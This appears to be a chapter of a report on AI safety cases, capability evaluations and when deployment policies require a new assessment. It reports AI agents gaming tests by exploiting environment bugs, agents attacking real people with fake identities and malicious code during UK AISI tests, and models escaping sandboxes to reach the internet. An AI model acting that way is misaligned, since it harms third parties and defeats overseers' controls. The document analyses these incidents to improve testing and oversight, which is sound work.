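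The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical safeguards. Developers should clean the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their training environments, and track whether models recognise tests, with limits beyond which a run may not proceed. They should use versions of the model from the run to attack the sandbox, and test every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. A live monitor should alert staff and pause the run before harm occurs.

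The requirement to test every reachable service comes closest to treating affordances as premises of a safety case's argument. A model that can break out of a seemingly harmless internet cache has internet access, and a safety case that recorded only the tools the developer meant to provide would miss this.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists several operational proposals: written dissents that imagine how the run might go wrong, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, an account of the remaining risks, and the technical means to pause or reverse a run. He considers them far better than current practice but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also like OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting blocked attempts would help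 in a dynamic safety case because they are evidence against a claim that the model is trustworthy, even though they leave the control claim intact.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers internal and external deployment. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. During training, when it is least sure of a model's behaviour, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It thinks frontier models should have no live internet access at this stage. As models gain broader access, it relies more on their alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

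As affordances increase, OpenAI moves from what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument towards a trustworthiness argument. The safety case during training may depend on the model having no live internet access. That premise no longer holds once an employee uses the model with a browser, so the review at that point has to find new support for every claim that depended on it. OpenAI says it judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. That is the right question, but how much assurance the answer provides depends on the evidence for it and on who can reject it. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

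### False assurance and paperwork

Safety cases have long been used in other industries, where critics have warned that they can create false confidence. According to Clymer and colleagues, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson holds that safety arguments often omit important threats and that reviewers may miss the gaps. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern in 2009 after analysing the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He proposed replacing the safety case with a "risk case", so that reviewers would focus on how the system could fail.

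Confirmation bias is part of the danger. A team trying to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and stop once it has enough. For example, one of the defeaters Goemans and colleagues list is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks on which the system does badly, which makes it appear less dangerous. At the insurer, the engineers who want to launch in September would also decide which March claims count as "kept".

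Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, and that reviewers decide between the two much as in a trial. The insurer could do this at little expense by asking a colleague with no stake in the launch to start from the mailbox and consider what an outsider might now do with it, before reading the engineers' list. The method addresses the gaps that worried Leveson, but it works only if the critics have comparable skill, time and access, so Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund them.

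There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues note that such evidence is hard to produce, and that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Their opinion deserves limited weight, because people who write and review safety cases for a living are unlikely to think them useless, and serious accidents are too rare to reveal their mistakes often.

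A safety case can also become a formality whose conclusion is known in advance. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this to happen if companies may deploy a model whenever auditors accept their argument. He contends that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to make judgements without clear principles, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". He adds that a dangerous model can cause harm without being deployed, for example if someone steals it.

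Goemans and colleagues accept that some claims in a safety case may be false, but think even an imperfect case is better than the alternative, because developers already rely on similar arguments without writing them down. Writing the argument down lets outsiders see where they disagree. Clymer and colleagues would also turn parts of the argument into fixed rules, such as a requirement to secure the weights of any model that can copy itself across the internet. Reviewers would then have less room to make concessions.

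Westover's objection is strongest against claims about what a highly capable model would choose to do, and weaker against claims about a configuration. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether the insurer's mail server rejects an unapproved address. To judge whether the assistant would look for another way to send the file, the insurer depends largely on its supplier's evidence. If the insurer gives both claims the same green tick in its September case, its managers will not be able to tell which one an engineer has checked.

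## Dangerous-capability evaluations: what has to be run again

One claim in the insurer's March case was that the assistant could not produce working attack code. Developers support claims like this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure how well a system performs tasks that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a network. They usually publish the result as a score next to a model's name, but the score also depends on the tools and scaffold the model is given, how much time and text it is allowed, and the rule for counting successes. A change to any of these can make an old score a poor guide to what the system can do now.

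### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must work out without instructions. It shows unusually clearly how much a scaffold can contribute, though it does not measure a dangerous capability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, both published on the same day.

With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long. The table shows the score and cost of a run at four levels of reasoning effort.

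| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, OpenAI's features | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The second scaffold raised scores by 36 percentage points at maximum reasoning effort and by 80 at low effort, so testers could not have corrected the standard scaffold's scores by adding a fixed amount. Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard scaffold and almost none with the second.

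ARC Prize reasonably uses the standard scaffold to compare models from different companies on equal terms. But to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, evaluators need to test it with the scaffold a determined user would choose. A low score with a plain scaffold is weak evidence. Using different scaffolds for different models also distorts comparisons between them. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold.

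Better prompts, tools and scaffolds can improve a model after it has been trained. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gains. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to using more than five times as much, and some to more than 20 times.

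OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a newer estimate. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, so it has a reason to recommend them, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this result. The 2023 estimate is measured in training compute and the 2026 one in benchmark points, so comparing them does not show whether such gains are growing.

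### When an agent cheats on the test

The scoring rule can matter as much as the scaffold. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting a bug in the test environment to find the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

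| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

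How to score a run in which the model cheats depends on the claim being tested. If a developer wants to know whether a model can do an engineer's work, a run in which it steals the answer is a failure. But if the developer claims that the model cannot break into computer systems, a run in which it exploits a flaw in the test environment is some evidence against that claim, and scoring the run as a failure would hide that evidence. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a new scaffold may change how often it cheats as well as its score.

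### Safety margins and cheap screening tests

The safety margin in an inability claim, which allows for better scaffolds than the testers found, can be written as

upper limit of the measurement × expected gain from better elicitation < dangerous level

Suppose a developer believes that an agent could do serious harm once it can complete 40-hour software tasks, and that a better scaffold could triple its time horizon. METR estimated the time horizon of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes. Tripling the upper limit gives 17.5 hours, which leaves a margin below the 40-hour threshold. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper limit under METR's standard method is 40 hours, and tripling it gives 120 hours, so the developer could not rule out the harm this way. Both the factor of three and the 40-hour threshold are assumptions that a real developer would have to defend for the particular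 harm.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max built on its earlier finding that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create a risk of automated AI research or of models that copy themselves and spread. METR judged the new model to be such an improvement, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". The insurer could not use the same argument in September because its model's affordances had changed, even though the model itself had not.

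A company can also decide whether it needs a full evaluation by running a short screening test with the new tools connected. The tasks should be much easier than causing the real harm, and the company should run the full evaluation if the assistant solves any of them. Ten tasks are too few, because an assistant with a 10% chance of solving each task would fail all ten 35% of the time (0.9^10), assuming the tasks are independent. It would fail all 30 tasks in a longer test only about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

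### A procedure for testing again

When a system gains an affordance, its developer can work through six steps:

1. List the new affordances, including any that nobody intended. The insurer's engineers should check what the assistant can reach from the place where it runs code, and not only which tools they configured. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular told models that they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them, and one model broke into a real website whose address matched that of the fictional target.
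2. Find the threat models that the affordances open, meaning the ways in which somebody or the system itself could now cause harm. The insurer added four affordances, which makes six pairs to consider as well.
3. Run capability tests with affordances at least as wide as the deployment will allow. The time and token limits should be at least as generous too, and the scaffold should include the features that the supplier uses in its own products.
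4. Repeat the propensity tests in matched old and new settings, using the same harmful requests and harmless counterparts. Add tasks modelled on the deployment. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. The insurer would need tasks about claims and customer files.
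5. Test the safeguards in place, on the complete system, with people who try to get round them.
6. Record attempts as well as effects, including attempts that a safeguard blocks.

Capability tests often run with filters off because filters can hide the model's capabilities, but safeguard tests need the filters on. A company that runs one combined test with filters on cannot tell whether a harmless result came from the model or the filter.

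Testers should record attempts to reach real systems during the test, because finding them later takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had reached real systems during cyber evaluations. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. This wider search found no other case as severe.

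### How many runs a comparison needs

A clean result in *n* runs puts an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate. Comparing the old and new settings needs a different calculation, because testers want to be fairly sure of noticing a rise in the rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of runs in each setting is

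*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Failure rate in the old setting | Rate that testers want to detect in the new one | Runs in each setting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 247 |
| 2% | 7% | 266 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,137 |

The first row agrees with Cartagena and Teixeira, who calculated for their benchmark of refusals and forbidden tool calls that about 252 runs per group would reveal a difference of 10 to 13 percentage points. For the insurer, a failure in chat would be writing the harmful email, and a failure in the agent would be trying to send it. Before looking at any results, the insurer should choose the smallest rise in the failure rate that would change its decision. Otherwise, it may run 50 tests, find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that there is no difference.

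Repeated runs of one scenario are correlated, as are paraphrases of one request. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each configuration three times, so with a correlation of 0.5, their 252 runs would provide only about as much information as 126 independent ones. To check whether this affected their results, they kept one randomly chosen run from each configuration. Of the 16 significant differences between prompts, 13 remained significant.

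### UK AISI's tests in July 2026

Giving an agent more tools and access makes a capability test more informative, but it also lets the agent do real damage during the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how this happened in one of its routine cyber evaluations. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, where agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

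In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox.

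The institute gives the number of runs for Mythos 5 and Sol, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its runs. The confidence intervals in the table follow from these counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 10% to 36% |
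| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The five other models averaged about nine runs each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the rate measured for Mythos 5, so the evaluation does not show that any one of those models is safer.

The runs were also not independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used. OpenAI says that one of Sol's two actions involved access credentials that another company's agent had left exposed. Sol might not have taken that action if UK AISI had tested it on its own.

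An error in some prompts encouraged the behaviour by leading agents to believe they could not solve the task without going outside its limits. So did the failure to tell agents how they were allowed to use the internet. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so these errors do not fully explain the behaviour.

UK AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The testers had themselves assumed that a test configuration that was safe with weaker models would be safe with stronger ones, and it was not. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access, checks that tasks have a permitted solution, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s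 incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### From tests without safeguards to production

According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, Anthropic first responded that the test settings did not represent its production models and that the normal layers of protection were off. OpenAI also said the conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment. UK AISI agrees with both on this point and says it cannot estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

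The companies are right that the 21% for Mythos 5 does not predict what customers will see. The number of harmful actions in production depends on how often the agent attempts one and how many attempts the safeguards miss. UK AISI's runs provide evidence about attempts on one hard hacking task, but they did not include the production safeguards and so cannot show how many attempts those would miss. The attempt rate may also be much lower in production. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the Hugging Face incident, the production setup could cut such behaviour to less than 1% of the research rate.

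A much lower rate can still matter to a company with many customers. As an illustration, if the attempt rate fell from 21% to 0.21%, 10,000 comparable tasks would still produce about 21 attempts. If safeguards stopped 95% of those, about one would get through. The number that get through depends on both the attempt rate and the safeguards, so a developer needs to measure both in the production setting.

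Anthropic conceded more in its later analysis than in its first response. It said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 and three other models from a particular point in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays and the other models in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because all the models started from a situation that Mythos 5 had created, the figures measure how often each began the attack from that point, not how often it would have reached that point itself.

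In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated copies of the evaluation at UK AISI to test a possible defence of Mythos 5, that it thought the people it attacked were part of the simulation. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce its attack rate. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

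Outside researchers disagree about the July runs. In August, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who set up the test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research takes the behaviour very seriously because it appears in models from several companies that have strong financial reasons to prevent it. The October experiments support Hobbhahn's reading for Mythos 5, since the model kept attacking after the researchers removed the ambiguity about its target. Mitchell's point still applies to the possible damage, which depended on the open internet connection.

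UK AISI's September findings on GPT-6 Astra, including the 38.8% rate of developing and testing an unauthorised attack, came from tests on simulated targets, so the institute could observe the behaviour without putting outsiders at risk. The result is a strong reason to look for the same behaviour in Astra's production setting, but neither 38.8% nor Mythos 5's 21% is a production rate.

| Claim about the production system | What runs with safeguards off can show |
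|---|---|
| The model has the capability | They can prove it for the tools and budget in the test |
| The model may use it without being asked | They can prove that this happens in at least one setting |
| Customers will see it at the same rate | They cannot show this, because tasks, instructions and access differ |
| The production safeguards would stop it | They cannot show this without the safeguards |
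| A newer model with a lower rate has better values | They cannot show this alone, because the model may have recognised the test |

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. It says they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models recognized that they were being tested.

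### What the tests cost

Cost is a weak objection to some of this testing. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 in API fees to run the models for their entire benchmark of 17,496 planned runs, or about 0.7 cents per run, and collected all the data in two days. The fees do not cover their own work, which included writing mock tools, rules and 859 automated checks of the scoring.

Their runs were cheap because each needed only one to three calls to a model and software scored the results. Long tasks are far more expensive. A single ARC-AGI-3 run of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791, and ARC Prize's 12 combinations of scaffold and reasoning effort cost about $359,000 in total. A long run also yields only one result per task, which is partly why METR's intervals are so wide.

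Comparing models with people adds to the cost. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid each $115 per 90-minute session, plus a bonus for every game completed. If each person attended once, the total was about $57,500 before bonuses. Experts charge more, and tasks that test dangerous capabilities take them longer. If three specialists each attempted 20 tasks of 40 hours at $100 an hour, their pay alone would be $240,000.

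Some tests also need access that only the developer can grant. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Developers can refuse access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic did not give UK AISI the model before its release in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out.

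The insurer therefore has to rely on its supplier and outside testers for evidence about expert hacking, and should ask which tools, scaffold and budget they used. It can compare its March and September settings itself. To detect a rise in failures from 2% to 7%, it needs 532 runs, which would cost less than $4 at Cartagena and Teixeira's rate and less than $400 at a hundred times that rate. Most of the expense would be the engineers' time to build a mock mailbox and web pages, which they could reuse when the assistant next gains a tool.

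## Deployment policies: which changes require a new assessment

The insurer has the resources to test its assistant again, but somebody first has to decide that a new mailbox warrants a new test. Large AI developers make such decisions partly in advance, in published policies that describe trigger points, the events that require them to assess a model again. The policies clearly require a new assessment for a much more capable model, but are less clear about an old model with new tools.

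### From a threshold to a decision

Most of these policies use capability-gated deployment. When a model passes a capability threshold, the developer releases, restricts or withholds it, depending on whether the required safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both work this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features these policies share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for evaluations, which may take place during training, before deployment or after it.

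OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

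OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews a Capabilities Report, which contains the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

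Some of the thresholds explicitly mention tools. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In biology, a model can reach that level if it could be connected to equipment and complete the production of a biological threat by itself. OpenAI therefore cannot judge these thresholds from the weights alone. If better tools appear after the tests, a model that OpenAI rated below a threshold may belong above it. OpenAI accepts this and treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

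### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, has the most detailed triggers for a new assessment. It applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, a group assumed during drafting to be about 5 to 15 companies. The Code has two levels of assessment.

At the first level, the provider runs lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance. These tests need not meet the Code's full standards of rigour. The provider can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power used to run the model) or affordances. Depending on the results, it widens the assessment or moves to the second level.

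A full assessment has four steps. The provider identifies the large-scale risks from the model, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. It must do all this before it puts the model on the market, and must repeat the process when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds:

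1. A condition that the provider listed in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
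5. New developments have materially undermined the external validity of the old tests, materially improved the available methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

A provider can set precise triggers for a new assessment, because its report to the EU's AI Office must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, if the justification depends on the model having no access to email, the provider can say so in the report. Adding a mailbox will then require a new assessment, without any argument about whether the change is "material".

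A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment before the changed version goes on the market. If something else, such as an incident, gives the provider grounds to update its report, it has a "reasonable" time to do so. The existing version can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the provider finds that the risks have become unacceptable or soon will. In that case, the provider must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

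For its most capable models, the provider must also update the report at least every six months. The provider can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier model for every risk the provider identified.

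The provider does not have to repeat the parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. If it adds a browser, for example, its tests of what the model knows about pathogens may still be valid, but it has to redo its tests of what the model can do online. The new tests have to use the scaffolds and tools the provider expects the model to have when deployed, so a chat test is not enough for a model that the provider plans to sell as an agent.

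### When a model counts as similarly safe

The Code requires less work for a model that is similar to a "safe reference model", meaning one with acceptable risks. For instance, the provider does not have to bring in independent evaluators for the risk in question. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed a full assessment whose report the AI Office already has. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, behaviour and affordances, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

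A model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-related capability, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and the provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

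The third condition does not mention affordances, although Measure 7.6 does. Suppose a provider sells a model as a chatbot and later offers the same weights with tools for running code and moving money. The benchmark scores may be identical if the benchmarks never use those tools, and the capabilities, propensities and safeguards may appear unchanged. Only the first condition and the reference to other grounds would prevent the provider from treating the agent as similarly safe, and both depend on someone at the company considering what the agent could do with the new tools.

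If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. During that time, the second model can remain on sale based on a comparison that is no longer valid.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The Preparedness Framework covers a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, updates that unexpectedly increase capability, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. Another is a significant change in a model's deployment conditions, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant new features, if the change means that existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

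A new tool can therefore require a new assessment, but OpenAI has to judge whether the feature is significant and whether the old reports still apply. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because existing ones can be reused. This is sensible when a safeguard works the same way in both products, but reusing the insurer's filter is risky because it does not cover tool calls.

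OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations and its commitments under the Code. Its triggers are narrower than the Code's in several places:

- The Code requires lighter tests at appropriate trigger points. OpenAI says that it "may from time to time" conduct them.
- The Code's examples include changed affordances and a changed integration into any AI system. OpenAI's examples are further training, a serious incident, and use or integrations "into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk.
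- The Code excuses a six-monthly update if capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, and only material changes in them.

Read literally, the last point would let OpenAI give a model a new tool, conclude that its capabilities had not changed, and skip the six-monthly update. But the framework is a public summary, and the fuller version that the AI Office receives may be stricter. OpenAI also makes a general promise to update a report once it has grounds to think the old justification has been materially undermined, and its examples do not limit that promise.

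Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Version 2 of the framework, the source of the terms described here, requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI wrote that version, it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework 11 days after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

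### State laws

The Frontier Governance Framework is also OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). As passed in 2025, the Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial; the Act does not set a test.

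OpenAI's framework does not separately define a substantial modification. The nearest equivalents are its triggers for lighter tests, which are the release of an updated model and reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A new tool might meet the second trigger, but an outsider could not tell in advance whether OpenAI would think so. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers will soon have to follow two state laws alongside the Code.

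Governments can also act after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit may make developers more careful about the next change, but it cannot replace testing that change beforehand.

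### Research, internal use and release

A company's own employees are often the first people to use a new model with real tools. The safety reviews that OpenAI requires under its policy of 18 November 2026 fall between three stages, which differ mainly in access:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated test environments, with no live internet | Containment and monitoring |
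| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems | The model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers and OpenAI's products give it | Alignment and system-level controls |

Each move to a new deployment setting automatically triggers a review, even if the weights haven't changed, because it gives the model new affordances. This is stricter than requiring a review only when somebody calls a change significant. The move from research to internal use deserves particular attention. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that staff often work with versions that lack the public model's guardrails, and that a malicious insider could misuse them. Models also write much of the code that companies use to develop and monitor later models, so a fault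 in one model could affect its successors.

The other policies cover internal use less fully. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to internal use only "in some cases", for risks from a model that gets around oversight. The EU Code requires continuous assessment throughout a model's life, but providers need not submit their report until they put the model on the market.

A review between stages does not catch changes within a stage. If an employee connects a model already in internal use to the payroll system, the model gains a dangerous affordance without moving to a new stage. A model can also gain an affordance that nobody meant to give it. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training used a flaw in the network configuration to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI could treat the access as a trigger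 only because it noticed it.

OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It has also extended monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools. These measures limit the damage that can occur between a change and the next assessment, but only if a monitor or a person recognises the problem.

### What the triggers miss

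The table compares the EU Code with OpenAI's two frameworks.

| Question | EU Code | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new tool count? | Yes, if the change is material | Yes, if it is a significant new feature that the old reports do not cover | Not named, but integrations that materially increase risk count |
| Does a new scaffold count? | Yes, if the model's use or integration changes materially | OpenAI reassesses its tests "as needed" when scaffolds improve | Named only for OpenAI's own systems |
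| Does a new user group count? | It can trigger lighter tests | Not named | Not named |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, in continuous assessment | Yes, for agents that substantially advance capability | In some cases |
| What does the developer repeat? | The parts of the full assessment that are no longer appropriate | Automated tests and the reports based on them | The risk assessment and the report |
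| Who decides? | The provider, which reports to the AI Office | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI, with advice from the same group and sometimes outside experts |
| What happens meanwhile? | Deliberate changes wait, while other updates follow in a reasonable time | A model at the High level waits for sufficient safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable risk |

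The largest gap concerns scaffolds that customers build after release. A customer can turn a chat model into an agent in an afternoon without telling the developer. Under the Code, the provider should test with scaffolds and tools that match the uses it has planned or knows of from similar models, and should monitor the market for others. These steps cover common designs, such as agents that write code, but not a design that nobody outside the customer's company has seen. The chapter does not require the customer to report such a design.

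The three documents also don't list a new system prompt as a reason to test again, even though Cartagena and Teixeira found that an agent's instructions strongly affect how safely it acts. A provider must include its system prompt in its report to the AI Office, but customers usually write their own prompts as well, and the report does not contain those.

Small changes can also add up. A developer could have called the first small drop in refusals in Chiang and colleagues' web agent immaterial. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, no single change may be large enough to require a new assessment, even if the latest version differs greatly from the one it tested. Comparing every version with the last one that passed a full assessment avoids this. The Code's six-monthly rule works this way, because it is based on what has changed since the last report.

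Finally, these policies concern disasters. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is far higher. If the insurer's assistant emails 3,000 medical claims to the wrong broker, it seriously harms customers and probably the insurer, but the harm is far below both frameworks' thresholds. Even a supplier that follows its policy perfectly may never have tested for this, so the insurer needs its own triggers for a new assessment.

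### Staged access and GPT-6 Astra

With staged access, a developer can release a system while withholding a particular affordance, or limiting it to certain users, until the relevant tests are complete. The Code lists staged access among its examples of safety measures, and suggests starting with vetted users and expanding access as monitoring results come in.

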